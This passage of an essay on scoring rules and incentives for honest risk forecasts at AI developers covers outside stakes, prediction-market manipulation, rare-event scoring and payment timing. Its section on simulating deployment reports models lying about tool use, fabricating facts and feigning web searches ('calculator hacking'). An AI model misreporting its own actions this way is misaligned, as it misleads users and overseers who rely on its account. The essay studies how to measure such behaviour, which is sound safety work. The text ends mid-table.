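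| Total with compensation | $79,000 | $74,960 |

Shading earns her $5,960 without compensation but costs her $4,040 with it. If she instead lost $100 for every point she reported, the elicitor would pay her $100 per point.

The $10,000 only makes up for what the engineer loses by being honest, though it may look like a bribe to raise the alarm. The elicitor could get the same effect by deducting $10,000 from everyone who stays below the threshold. In Boutilier's example of the mayor's ceremony, the forecaster whose relative owns the banquet hall would forfeit an amount equal to his benefit whenever the mayor hired the hall.

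Deductions are cheaper for the elicitor, but they give people a reason not to answer. An engineer may stay silent if she expects the release to go ahead without her answer. To prevent this, Boutilier requires that answering honestly never leave her worse off than abstaining and getting the decision she likes best. Meeting that condition can mean paying her the full difference between what her favourite and least favourite decisions are worth to her. Managers can avoid this expense by making the forecast part of the job, but an outside auditor usually can't.

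The greater difficulty is finding out how large the stake is. If the engineer stands to lose only $2,000 and is compensated $10,000, she gains $8,000 by reporting a risk at or above the threshold. Anyone whose honest estimate is up to 28 points below the threshold then has a reason to overstate the risk, so a large enough overestimate of the stake replaces one incentive to lie with another.

Boutilier bounds how much a forecaster can gain by misreporting when the elicitor knows what each decision is worth to the forecaster only to within a range of width δ. The elicitor might put the value of one decision too low by δ and the value of the other too high by δ, so the gain is at most 2δ. If she always uses the same point in each range, such as the midpoint, the gain is at most δ. Under Brier payments, a misreport of size d lowers the forecaster's expected payment by kd², so the report will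 be within √(2δ/k) of the forecaster's belief in the first case and √(δ/k) in the second.

If k is $100,000 and the elicitor knows the stakes to within $1,000, the two limits are about 14 and 10 points. To guarantee an error of at most one point, the elicitor would need to know the stakes to within $10. These are worst cases, and typical errors would be smaller. Even so, nobody can value an engineer's career prospects to the nearest $10, let alone her standing among colleagues. Her shareholding is on record, but the effect of her answer on the share price can only be guessed.

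Asking an engineer to state her stake won't solve the problem, because she has a reason to exaggerate it if she knows her compensation depends on her answer. Boutilier mentions preliminary work with Tuomas Sandholm suggesting that, in general, no scheme can get someone to report both her stake and her forecast honestly if the decision maker then does whatever looks best.

The company can remove some stakes without measuring them. If it promises that a delay for safety reasons will not reduce anyone's bonus, it removes the bonus part of the stake entirely. For bonuses, at least, this is a better use of money than increasing k.

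### Spreading the influence over many people

An elicitor can also weaken each person's motive to shade by asking many people and acting only on the average. If n people answer, one more point in the engineer's report raises the average by 1/n of a point, so her cost per unit falls from b to b/n and her shading falls to b/(2kn). With sixteen respondents, the five points of shading in the earlier example fall to 0.3. Everyone shades by that amount, so the average is also 0.3 points too low.

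Sixteen people with $100,000 each at risk have $1.6 million at risk in total, and a single engineer with a k of $1.6 million would also shade by 0.3 points. For the same total, the elicitor gets sixteen people's knowledge, and each of them has less to lose.

The dilution also depends on equal weights. If a team leader's answer counts for half of the total, her shading falls only by half, to 2.5 points. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) contains a similar result for a simplified market whose forecast is a weighted average of the traders' reports. These traders are tempted to misreport because the forecast affects the event, not because of an outside payment, but the limit on each trader's distortion also depends on her weight. A trader with a very large weight can make the whole forecast inaccurate.

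Averaging is less reliable when the stake depends on a threshold. Suppose all sixteen engineers believe the risk is 30%, and each will lose $10,000 if the average report reaches 10%. One engineer acting alone can lower the average by less than two points, so she gains nothing by shading her answer. But if the other fifteen report just under 10%, an honest answer from her raises the average to about 11% and costs her $10,000, while matching their answer lowers her expected score payment by about $4,000. It is therefore stable for everyone to answer honestly and also for everyone to shade, and an informal conversation could settle which one happens.

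The dilution disappears if the employer watches individual answers. The engineer's stake then depends on her own number rather than the average, so she shades by the full five points however many colleagues take part. If they all have the same stake, the average of 1,600 answers will be as wrong as the average of sixteen. Anthropic's staff know from the follow-ups to the Opus 4.6 survey that somebody may ask them about an unusual answer. An outside elicitor could keep the names to herself, but she would also have to hide the payments, because anyone who knows the fee, k and the outcome can work out the report from the amount paid.

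### Markets in which some traders want a particular price

In a prediction market, participants can respond to one another's forecasts instead of having them averaged. One common design is the market scoring rule, invented by the economist Robin Hanson. The market displays a current probability, and a trader who changes it receives the score of her new forecast minus the score of the one she replaced. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, note that this keeps the organizer from paying twice for the same information.

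A trader who trades once and has no other interests should move the probability to her own belief. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) point out in *Gaming Prediction Markets* that if she can trade again, her first trade affects her later profits, so she may earn more by misleading the other traders first and correcting them afterwards.

In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues study a trader with a stake outside the market, such as a vaccine maker that wants a high flu forecast because the government will use it to decide how much vaccine to buy. In their model, Alice has such a stake and trades first. Bob trades second, with information of his own and no outside stake. The market uses the logarithmic scoring rule.

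In one of their numerical cases, Alice's evidence leads her to a probability of either 64% or 54%, and her outside payoff equals the final market probability, in the same units as her score. If Bob trusted her reports, Alice would report 64% even when she believed 54%. The lie would lower her expected score by about 0.02 but raise her outside payoff by 0.10. Bob therefore has no reason to believe a report of 64%.

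However, if Alice believes 64%, she can report about 75%. If she believed 54%, claiming 75% would lose her 0.10 in score, which is the most she could hope to gain by it, so she wouldn't bother. Bob can therefore infer from the 75% that Alice has the stronger evidence, and he moves the market to the right probability given what they both know. Alice loses about 0.03 in score by exaggerating, but the final forecast is as good as if she had been honest. Chen and colleagues compare her to a worker in Michael Spence's model of the job market, who pays for an education that teaches her nothing useful because a less able worker would find it too expensive.

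This requires Bob to know about the stake. Suppose he knows only that Alice may have one. If she has no stake and believes 64%, she reports 64%. If she has a large enough stake and believes 54%, she also reports 64%, and Bob cannot tell the two cases apart. Chen and colleagues prove that some information is then always lost, however small the chance that Alice has the stake. An AI developer's internal market might therefore work better if traders could see who held shares and how many, although some employees would understandably object. Even when the stake is known, there can be other equilibria in which Bob learns little or nothing from Alice's report.

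The Brier rule also makes it harder for an honest forecaster to prove that she is honest, because its penalties are bounded. Chen and colleagues extend their analysis to other proper rules, some of which have the same problem. Suppose one engineer puts the risk at 5%, another puts it at 10%, and each loses $10,000 if the final estimate exceeds 7%. The first would like to show that she is not the second. But with k at $100,000, reporting 0 would lower the second engineer's expected score payment by only $1,000, and she would accept that to save $10,000. The first engineer therefore cannot distinguish herself with any report, however low. The logarithmic rule, whose penalties have no upper limit, would deter the second engineer from reporting 0.

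Other traders want to hide what they know, whether it makes the event more or less likely. In a model from Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami's *Composition of Markets with Conflicting Incentives* (2010), Alice trades in one market before she and Bob trade in a second market on a related question. If she is honest in the first, Bob learns what she knows and takes profits in the second that she could have made. She stays honest as long as the stakes in the second market are no more than a certain multiple of those in the first. The multiple depends on how her information bears on the two questions, and in some cases she stays honest however large the second market's stakes are. An engineer is in much the same position if an auditor questions her before she can bet on her company's next release in a public market, so the auditor's k has to be large relative to what she could earn by hiding what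 she knows.

Employees may also be able to change the result they are betting on. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) models two colleagues who work on a project while trading on whether it will succeed. Managers fear that such a market will tempt people to slack off and bet on failure. In the model, which uses the quadratic rule, the colleagues report honestly and work as hard as they would without the market if hard work brings them a net cost or a net reward within a certain range. If it brings neither, they may distort both their reports and their effort. The result depends on strong assumptions, including that each colleague treats the other as short-sighted.

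No score payment is large enough to deter a trader who does not care about losing money. Huang and Shoham consider such a manipulator in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* and propose limiting how far the price can move. This resembles capping each person's weight in an average. However, Di and colleagues point out that trading limits may prevent honest traders from fully expressing their beliefs.

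Compensation is expensive in a market too. Normally, the organizer of a market scoring rule can add traders without increasing the most she might have to pay. But when traders have stakes in the decision, Boutilier finds that a subsidy proportional to their number seems unavoidable. Letting those with the largest stakes trade first can help.

The experimental evidence is more encouraging than the theory. Chen and colleagues describe a laboratory market run by Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, in which half the participants earned extra money if prices were high. These participants tried to push prices up, but the others knew that some traders had this motive and accepted trades at lower prices. The market was no less accurate as a result. In a real market on the 1999 Berlin state election, one party emailed its members urging them to buy its contracts, but the price moved only temporarily.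 Both markets had traders who could profit by correcting the manipulators. Inside an AI developer, most traders may own shares in the company and want the same answer, and there may be too few others to correct them.

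## Why does the Brier rule say so little about rare events?

The Brier rule measures errors in percentage points, and a forecaster who understates the probability of a rare event can be off by only a few. An engineer who believes that a release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster expects a loss of 0.0099 if she reports 1% and 0.0100 if she reports 0. Reporting 0 therefore raises her expected loss by only 0.0001, or $10 at a score stake of $100,000. Almost any outside stake would outweigh that, as the formulas above imply. Even an engineer with no outside stake has little reason to spend an afternoon working out whether the risk is 1% or 0.1%.

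### A tenfold understatement under two rules

Suppose she reports 0.1%, a tenth of what she believes. Under the Brier rule her expected penalty is 0.009², or 0.000081. Under the logarithmic rule, with ln for the natural logarithm, it is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.0141

A fairer way to compare these two penalties is to measure each against the same rule's penalty for an everyday error, such as reporting 40% when one believes 50%. Comparing them directly proves nothing, because an elicitor can multiply either rule by any constant.

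| | Brier rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Believes 50%, reports 40% | 0.01 | 0.0204 |
| Believes 1%, reports 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| Rare-event penalty as a share of the everyday one | 0.8% | 69% |

An elicitor could build either the Brier rule or the logarithmic rule from many small bets like the one at a 10% threshold described earlier, with one at every probability between 0 and 100%. An engineer who shades her report from 1% to 0.1% gives up the bets between those figures. In the Brier rule, all the bets are the same size, so she gives up very little. In the logarithmic rule, the size of the bet at probability t is proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), so the bet at 0.5% is about fifty times as large as the bet at 50%.

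The Brier rule also penalises overestimates and underestimates equally if they are off by the same number of percentage points. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, takes an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000. A forecast of 0 has a better expected score than a forecast of 1 in 400, although 1 in 400 is a decent estimate and 0 means the event is impossible. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, state more generally that for any event with a probability below 50%, a forecast of 0 has a better expected score than any forecast above twice the true probability. They also used 1 in 1,000 in their example, because it was roughly the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near the Italian city of L'Aquila in the days before the one that struck in 2009.

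Jewson's conclusion that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score seems too sweeping for rain, where a few tenths of a percentage point rarely change what anyone does. But a developer might reasonably release a model with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing thousands of people and hold back one with a 1 in 100 chance, and the Brier rule gives those two estimates nearly the same score.

The drawback of the logarithmic rule is that its losses have no upper limit. Suppose the elicitor scales both rules so that the everyday error costs $1,000, by setting k to $100,000 for the Brier rule and charging about $49,000 per unit of logarithmic loss. The tenfold understatement then costs the engineer $8 under the Brier rule and about $690 under the logarithmic one. But if the disaster happens after she has reported 0.1%, she loses about $340,000 under the logarithmic rule. If she had reported one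 in a million, she would lose about $680,000.

An elicitor can limit these losses by refusing reports below some floor, say 0.1%. Anyone who thinks the risk is lower than that will report the floor, so the elicitor learns nothing about smaller risks. Above the floor, the logarithmic rule rewards honesty about rare events much more cheaply than the Brier rule. For the same understatement to cost $690 under the Brier rule, k would have to be about $8.5 million, and the engineer would lose nearly all of it if the disaster happened. Serafini and colleagues suggest the logarithmic rule where overconfidence could put lives at risk, but warn that a few observations can dominate such scores. Neither rule deters anyone from understating the risk of a disaster that would make the money worthless.

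### How long a track record would have to be

An elicitor who cannot afford a large stake can compare forecasters' scores over many questions, but a dishonest forecaster may still finish ahead. Suppose events happen 1% of the time, and one engineer reports 1% on every question while her colleague reports 0.1%. Each time nothing happens, the colleague scores better by about 0.0001. Each time an event happens, the honest engineer scores better by about 0.018, enough to offset her losses on about 180 questions where nothing happens. Over 100 questions, there is a 37% chance that no event happens and the colleague finishes ahead.

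Serafini and colleagues give the mean and variance of such score differences. If the true probability is p and the colleague reports r, the honest engineer's average lead is (p − r)² per question, and the standard deviation is 2(p − r)√(p(1 − p)). For the lead to equal two standard errors, the elicitor needs

N = 16p(1 − p)/(p − r)²

independent questions. With p at 1% and r at 0.1%, that is about 2,000 questions, of which about 20 will end in an event. The logarithmic rule brings the number down to about 1,100, which is still more than any developer's staff will answer about disasters.

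Rarer events need even more data. In an example from Serafini and colleagues, two forecasters each assign a single probability of an earthquake to every one of 10,000 map cells. One says 1 in 1,000 and the other says a third of that. Using confidence intervals, Serafini and colleagues find that the data favour the higher forecast only if more than 12 cells have an earthquake, and the lower one only if fewer than two do. If 1 in 1,000 is correct, the expected number is ten, and the comparison is inconclusive about four times in five.

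Ruling out a given level of risk takes fewer trials. If the true chance were 1%, the probability of seeing no event in 300 trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%, so about 300 event-free trials are enough to reject 1% at the 95% level. Rejecting 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the whole industry released thirty comparable models a year, it would need ten years to collect 300 trials. The releases would also have to be independent, which is doubtful when developers copy one another's training methods and safeguards. Asking more employees doesn't add trials, because sixteen forecasts about the same release are all scored against one outcome.

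### What a good average score can hide

Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who separated consistency from quality, showed in 1973 how to split an average Brier loss into three parts:

Brier loss = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

To calculate them, we group the questions by the probability the forecaster reported. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's reported probability and the fraction of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that fraction and the base rate, which is the fraction of events that happened across all the questions. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

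Four imaginary forecasters answer the same 10,000 questions, of which 100 end in an event. The figures are in ten-thousandths, so 99 means 0.0099.

| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 0 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| 0 every time | 1 | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| 9.1% for 1,000 riskier cases, 0.1% for the rest | 0 | 7.29 | 99 | 91.71 |
| 9.1% for the same 1,000 cases, 0 for the rest | 0.009 | 7.29 | 99 | 91.719 |

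The forecaster who says 1% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in deciding which release to hold back. Her loss of 0.0099 still looks very good next to the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The forecaster in the bottom row said 0% in 9,000 cases, nine of which ended in an event. Saying 0% instead of the actual rate of 0.1% in those cases added less than a millionth to her loss.

Low losses on rare events have misled people in medicine too. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns clinical researchers against comparing losses across groups of patients with different risks, and against taking a low loss as a sign of good calibration. In Hoessly's simulations, perfect forecasts had a median loss of 0.168 on one set of patients and 0.054 on another, where the risks were lower. Adding ten percentage points to every forecast in the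 lower-risk set raised its loss only to 0.064, still far below the loss of perfect forecasts for the other patients. Hoessly also points out that a forecaster who does no better than the base rate may still be as good as anyone could be. This would be true if every release carried about the same risk.

Averaging questions about rare events with ordinary ones makes the problem worse. Suppose an engineer answers 95 ordinary questions about benchmarks and release dates, with an average loss of 0.10, and five questions about disasters, each of which she privately gives a 1% chance. Reporting 0 on all five raises her expected average loss across the 100 questions by 0.000005. Cutting her loss on the ordinary questions by 1% would lower that average by 190 times as much. An elicitor should therefore score the disaster questions separately.

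### Choosing a base rate without a precedent

All this assumes that somebody knows the base rate. If an event has never happened, its frequency so far is 0, which is an unwise forecast for anything that could happen. Statisticians often avoid this by adding imaginary cases to the record. Laplace's rule adds one event and one non-event, so the estimate after N trials without an event is 1/(N + 2). Jeffreys' rule adds half of each, which gives 0.5/(N + 1).

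After ten releases without a disaster, an engineer would estimate the risk for the next release at 8.3% using Laplace's rule or 4.5% using the Jeffreys prior. If she counted fifty releases by several companies instead, she would get 1.9% or 1.0%. She could defend any of the four, so if she has an outside stake, she can choose whichever suits her without saying anything demonstrably false. All four may also be badly wrong, because she can learn almost nothing about a model capable of causing the disaster from uneventful releases of models too weak to cause it.

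*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) starts from harms that people already cause without AI. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues use past frequencies and case histories to estimate how often attackers try and succeed unaided, then ask experts how much a model of a given ability would add. This works best where there are records of past harm. For biological weapons, the lack of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper limit on the rate. There is no past rate to start from for people losing control of an AI system. Murray and colleagues also consider reports of AI incidents too scarce for robust statistics.

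*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), which borrows methods from nuclear power and aerospace, recommends estimating unprecedented events only to within coarse bands, such as powers of ten. This is sensible advice for a decision-maker, who may need to know only whether a risk is nearer 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. But Brier scoring would give staff little incentive to report the band they believe. Someone who believes a risk is 0.1% and reports 0.01%, one band lower, raises their expected loss by less than a millionth.

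### Predicting how often a model misbehaves

An elicitor can learn much more by asking about something that happens often. The best recent example is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which forecast how often a new model, GPT-5.4, would misbehave in twenty ways, from producing disallowed sexual content to lying about its use of tools. The researchers took users' conversations with an earlier model, deleted that model's last reply and had GPT-5.4 write a new one. An AI grader then counted the bad replies. After the release, they applied the same grader to about 700,000 real conversations.

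A single forecast of this kind is worth more than a long list of forecasts about disasters. At a rate of 35 in 100,000, for example, 700,000 conversations contain about 250 cases, enough to measure the rate to within several percent. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts for GPT-5.4 and two earlier models studied in retrospect were off by a median factor of 1.5. When a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time.

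However, the simulation did not beat the simplest base-rate forecast, which was that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. The predecessor's rate of 11 would have been a much closer forecast.

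The researchers mostly report their errors as ratios, because they cared more about large proportional errors than absolute ones. Ratios are poorly suited to statistical tests, so they compared their forecasts with the simpler ones using a logarithmic rule, which matches the way they sampled and counted replies. They also used Jeffreys' rule to avoid predicting a rate of exactly zero. The choice of scoring rule strongly affects how much each error counts. For fabricated facts, they predicted 127 cases per 100,000 and found 322, so the prediction was too low by a factor of 2.5. Squared error penalises that miss 34 times as heavily as the one on calculator hacking, where they were off by a factor of 21. The logarithmic rule penalises it only about 1.4 times as heavily.

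Only the team's first forecasts, registered on 6 March 2026, came before GPT-5.4's release. The team then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The original forecasts did not beat the old rates either. After seeing the outcomes, the team also found and corrected a transcription error that had made its method look better than it was. A developer could have hidden all of this by publishing only its final figures.

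A simulation produced these forecasts, but an elicitor could ask engineers to predict the same twenty rates and pay them by how close they come. The old rates would be a hard benchmark to beat. OpenAI has since used the simulation method on models doing software work inside the company. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company can check this forecast against its own logs. OpenAI cautioned in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

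The method cannot measure the rarest failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Two other techniques can estimate the risk of rarer failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes one that samples from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and corrects for the difference. It can estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer from 500 samples.

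In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate instead. They measure the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to each of several hundred requests, then use the ten highest chances to predict the worst result from a much larger set. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is respectable accuracy for events so rare that most people are guessing. But they tested the method on artificial sets of requests, not on the users of a released model, so their results are weaker evidence than the OpenAI study about what happens after a release.

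### From incidents to disasters

Precursor incidents, such as a model breaking into an outside system during a test, are closer to a disaster than a harmful answer is, and they are common enough to reduce the number of questions needed. By the formula above, it takes about 2,000 questions to expose a colleague who reports a tenth of the true probability when that probability is 1%, about 180 when it is 10%, and fewer than 50 when it is 30%. A company that asked fifteen separate questions a month about incidents in the 10% range would reach 180 within a year.

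Quantitative risk models go further and break the whole path to a disaster into steps. US aviation rules, which Murray and colleagues cite as a model, require that failures severe enough to prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. That is about 114,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, so engineers have to calculate the failure rate from the failure rates of parts. To estimate the risk from cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of getting through every stage and the damage from a success. Relevant experts seem able to judge single steps. When the team sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of them deliberately false, the expert objected to all three, though this tested only one person.

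Scoring the steps can penalize dishonesty far more heavily. If a path has seven steps, each with a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.78%. An engineer who reports 40% for every step implies a chance of 0.16%, an understatement by a factor of nearly five. This would add about 0.00004 to her expected Brier loss if the elicitor scored only the final outcome, but about 0.02, roughly 500 times as much, if the elicitor scored each step that events reach.

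This advantage disappears when the honest answer for each step is close to certainty. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) found that to have 95% confidence in a small structured argument that a system is safe, with seven parts, they needed about 99.3% confidence in every part. An engineer who is 98% confident in each part but reports 99.3% adds less than 0.0002 to her expected loss on each. Her real doubt about the conclusion is 13%, but her reports imply only 5%. Barrett and colleagues note that an argument with several independent lines of support might not need such extreme confidence.

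Risk models can also leave out the worst cases. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model probably underestimates total risk when a few extreme outcomes cause most of the harm, and that their choice of scenarios leans towards what has happened before.

The chance that a serious incident becomes a disaster is the hardest part to score. Suppose an engineer believes that there is a 10% chance of a model breaking into an outside system this year, and that 1% of such break-ins would end in disaster, which implies a 0.1% risk of disaster. The elicitor can score the 10% forecast by the end of the year. But the engineer can report that figure honestly and report the 1% as 0.1%, which cuts the implied risk to a tenth. This raises her expected Brier penalty by 0.000081 if a break-in happens, and the forecast isn't scored otherwise.

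## What if the answer comes late, or comes with a catastrophe?

The proof that Brier scoring rewards honesty assumes that a dollar is worth as much to the forecaster if the event happens as if it doesn't. A catastrophe can make this assumption false by leaving her ruined or dead. Delay can also make it false, if she would be paid sooner when the event happens than when it doesn't. In either case, the estimate that serves her best differs from the one she believes, even if she doesn't care how her estimate affects the company.

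### How unequal payments distort the report

Suppose a dollar is worth w₁ to an engineer if the event happens and w₀ if it does not. Her expected loss, in terms of what the money is worth to her, is then

k[w₁p(1 − r)² + w₀(1 − p)r²]

Raising r slightly changes this at the rate 2k[w₀(1 − p)r − w₁p(1 − r)]. At her best report the rate is zero, which gives

r = w₁p/(w₁p + w₀(1 − p))

If w₁ and w₀ are equal, her best report is r = p. Otherwise, the odds of her best report, r/(1 − r), equal her true odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by w₁/w₀.

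The engineer's best report, r, does not depend on the score stake k, so the elicitor cannot fix the problem by raising k, as she can when the forecaster has a stake in the report. Switching to the logarithmic rule doesn't help either, because under any proper rule the engineer does best by answering like someone who believed r instead of p and valued money equally in both outcomes.

Whoever collects the estimates also cannot detect the distortion from the report. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, explains that choices among payments cannot reveal a person's beliefs unless one assumes that money is equally valuable to them whatever happens. A report of 1% could come from an engineer who believes 1% and values money equally whether or not the event happens, or from one who believes 10% and values a dollar after the event at an eleventh of its usual worth.

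### A catastrophe after which nobody collects

If the event would kill everyone, w₁ is zero and the engineer's best report is 0, whatever she believes. Suppose she puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10%, roughly the figure Evan Hubinger gave in public, and k is $100,000. Reporting 10% instead of 0 costs her $1,000 if humanity survives and gains her nothing if it does not. If k were $1 million, honesty would cost her $10,000. An elicitor who wants honest people to report their estimates of extinction risk would do better not to pay them by this score.

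Smaller disasters cause a milder version of the problem. If the developer owes the payment and the disaster might bankrupt it, the engineer may think she has only a one-in-five chance of collecting if the disaster happens. That makes w₁ a fifth of w₀, and she reports about 1% when she believes 5%. The elicitor can avoid this by depositing the money with a bank before asking the question, provided the bank would survive the disaster.

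### A disaster that takes her savings with it

An engineer who survives a disaster may need a scoring payment more than she would have otherwise. Suppose she has $500,000 in company shares and $100,000 in savings, and the disaster would make the shares worthless. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar to someone is inversely proportional to their wealth. On that assumption, a small payment is worth six times as much to her if the disaster leaves her with $100,000 as it is if she still has $600,000. She then reports a 24% chance of disaster when she believes the chance is 5%. The high report works as insurance because it pays her more if she loses her shares.

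In the earlier examples, an engineer with shares had a reason to understate the risk because she feared that her report would lower their price. The same shares can therefore push her estimate up or down.

Making the payments small does not avoid the problem. The statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that an elicitor can ignore the declining value of each extra dollar if the sums are small enough, but *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation* (Kadane and Winkler, 1987) shows that the expert's fortune, leaving aside the payments for the forecast, must also be independent of the event. In the example above, it depends on the event, and the factor of six is the same whether k is $1,000 or $1.

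Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler's 1988 paper, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) as *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, compares three ways to elicit an expert's probability for an event: scoring rules, lotteries, and promissory notes that pay a fixed sum if the event happens. All three recover her true belief if every dollar is worth the same to her. If extra dollars are worth less to her as she gets richer, lotteries still work as long as she has no other stake in the event, while scoring rules and notes also need the payments to be very small. If she does have another stake, all three methods can fail.

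Kadane and Winkler found particularly extreme results in an example with a market at equilibrium, and the formula shows how these can arise. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs 4 cents. An engineer who believes the risk is 10% will keep buying until she stands to win so much that an extra dollar in that outcome is no longer worth the price to her. At that point, her best report to an auditor offering small payments is 4%. A colleague who believes the risk is 1% will sell contracts until his best report is also 4%. If both can trade as much as they like, they will both report the market price, and the auditor will learn nothing about their beliefs.

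A forecaster may also expect people to look at her estimate only if there is a disaster. This makes w₀ zero, so her best report is 100%. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated an ideal forecaster and an "extremist" who added a large constant to every forecast. Over all outcomes, the ideal forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. Such selective scrutiny can lead to prosecution. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after the L'Aquila earthquake, although the Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015.

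### Collecting as soon as the event happens

Delay matters because many questions can settle early in only one direction. If an auditor asks whether a model will cause a serious incident within five years, an incident next month would settle the answer as yes, but the auditor can't know the answer is no until the five years are up.

Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, illustrate the effect with a best-of-three series in which Alice has already beaten Bob once. A forecaster says how likely Alice is to win the series and collects her payment when it ends. Alice can win in the second game or the third, but Bob can win only in the third. Suppose the forecaster values a payment after the second game at 1 + d times the same payment after the third. Then w₀ is 1, and

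w₁ = 1 + d × (share of Alice's series wins that come in the second game)

If the players are evenly matched, Alice has a 50% chance of winning in the second game and a 25% chance of winning in the third, for a total of 75%. Two thirds of her wins therefore come in the second game. If d is 0.1, w₁ is about 1.067 and the forecaster's best report is 76.2%. If d is 1, the best report rises to 83.3%. If the question were whether Bob will win, the same impatience would push the forecaster's report below the true 25%.

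Hoga and Lehmann prove a similar result for questions about when something will happen. The forecaster states, for every date, the probability that the event will have happened by then, and the elicitor adds up the Brier losses across all the dates. If the elicitor pays when the event happens, an impatient forecaster does best by shifting probability towards earlier dates. For example, a forecaster might be sure that an event will happen within ten years and think it equally likely at any time. If she discounts later payments at a continuous rate of 10% a year, she does best to report a 62% chance that it happens in the first five years, instead of 50%.

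Some forecasters admit that they care less about answers that come late. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) quotes a highly ranked user of the site CSET-Foretell on whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against a large technology company. He wrote that a yes would earn him many points, while a no would take years, by which time "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions".

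A platform can create the same bias in patient forecasters by averaging their scores over the time a question stays open, as Good Judgment Open did. In Sempere and Lawsen's example, an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, the question stays open for the rest of the year and settles as no. A forecast for those two weeks makes up the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it otherwise. With w₁ at 1 and w₀ at 2/52, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 74%. The weights would be equal if the platform divided the total score by the question's planned length, even when the question settles early.

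Hoga and Lehmann looked for signs of impatience on Metaculus, which awards points as soon as moderators settle a question. They classified its yes-or-no questions by hand. One group had 775 questions with fixed dates, such as who would control the US Senate after the 2022 election. Another had 798 questions about events that could happen early but could not be ruled out early, such as whether Emmanuel Macron would dissolve the French National Assembly before the end of his term. They could not observe what anyone believed, so they compared forecasts with how often the events happened. Their main analysis compared each of 202 active forecasters' predictions in one group with the same person's predictions in the other, and reweighted the questions to balance their topics.

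When these forecasters said 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on fixed-date questions and 17.1% of the time on the others. After the adjustments, events that happened 30% of the time received an average forecast of 32.9% if the date was fixed and 36.4% if they could happen early. For events that happened 70% of the time, the gap was almost nine points. For events that happen 10% of the time, the fitted estimates imply a gap of about one point, so the effect may be small for the less likely events that most worry AI developers.

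The gap looks real, but impatience may not be the whole explanation. Forecasters might also expect too much to happen before deadlines. Hoga and Lehmann reply that forecasts were too low on 197 questions that could only be ruled out early, as we would expect from impatient forecasters. This helps, but the pattern was less clear there, and most of those questions were about sports and other competitions. The effect is also surprisingly large. Half the forecasts covered less than 118 days. To produce the gap at 30% over 118 days, forecasters would have to discount their points at around 90% a year, if they thought the event equally likely on any day. People may be that impatient about points, but they would probably be more patient about money.

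Hoga and Lehmann suspect that the incentive distorted forecasts in their data much less than it could have, because people like to be honest and may not notice the chance to gain. They expect larger distortions over longer periods but caution against applying their estimate to other settings.

### Biases that need not cancel

An engineer has reason to report a lower probability of disaster if payment would be hard to collect afterwards, and a higher one if share prices would fall or payment would come early. The table gives the best report in each case for an engineer who believes the risk is 5%. The row on early payment assumes a five-year question, an event equally likely at any time and a continuous discount rate of 20% a year.

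| Situation | w₁/w₀ | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can collect after the event | 0 | 0% |
| One in five chance of collecting after the event | 0.2 | 1.0% |
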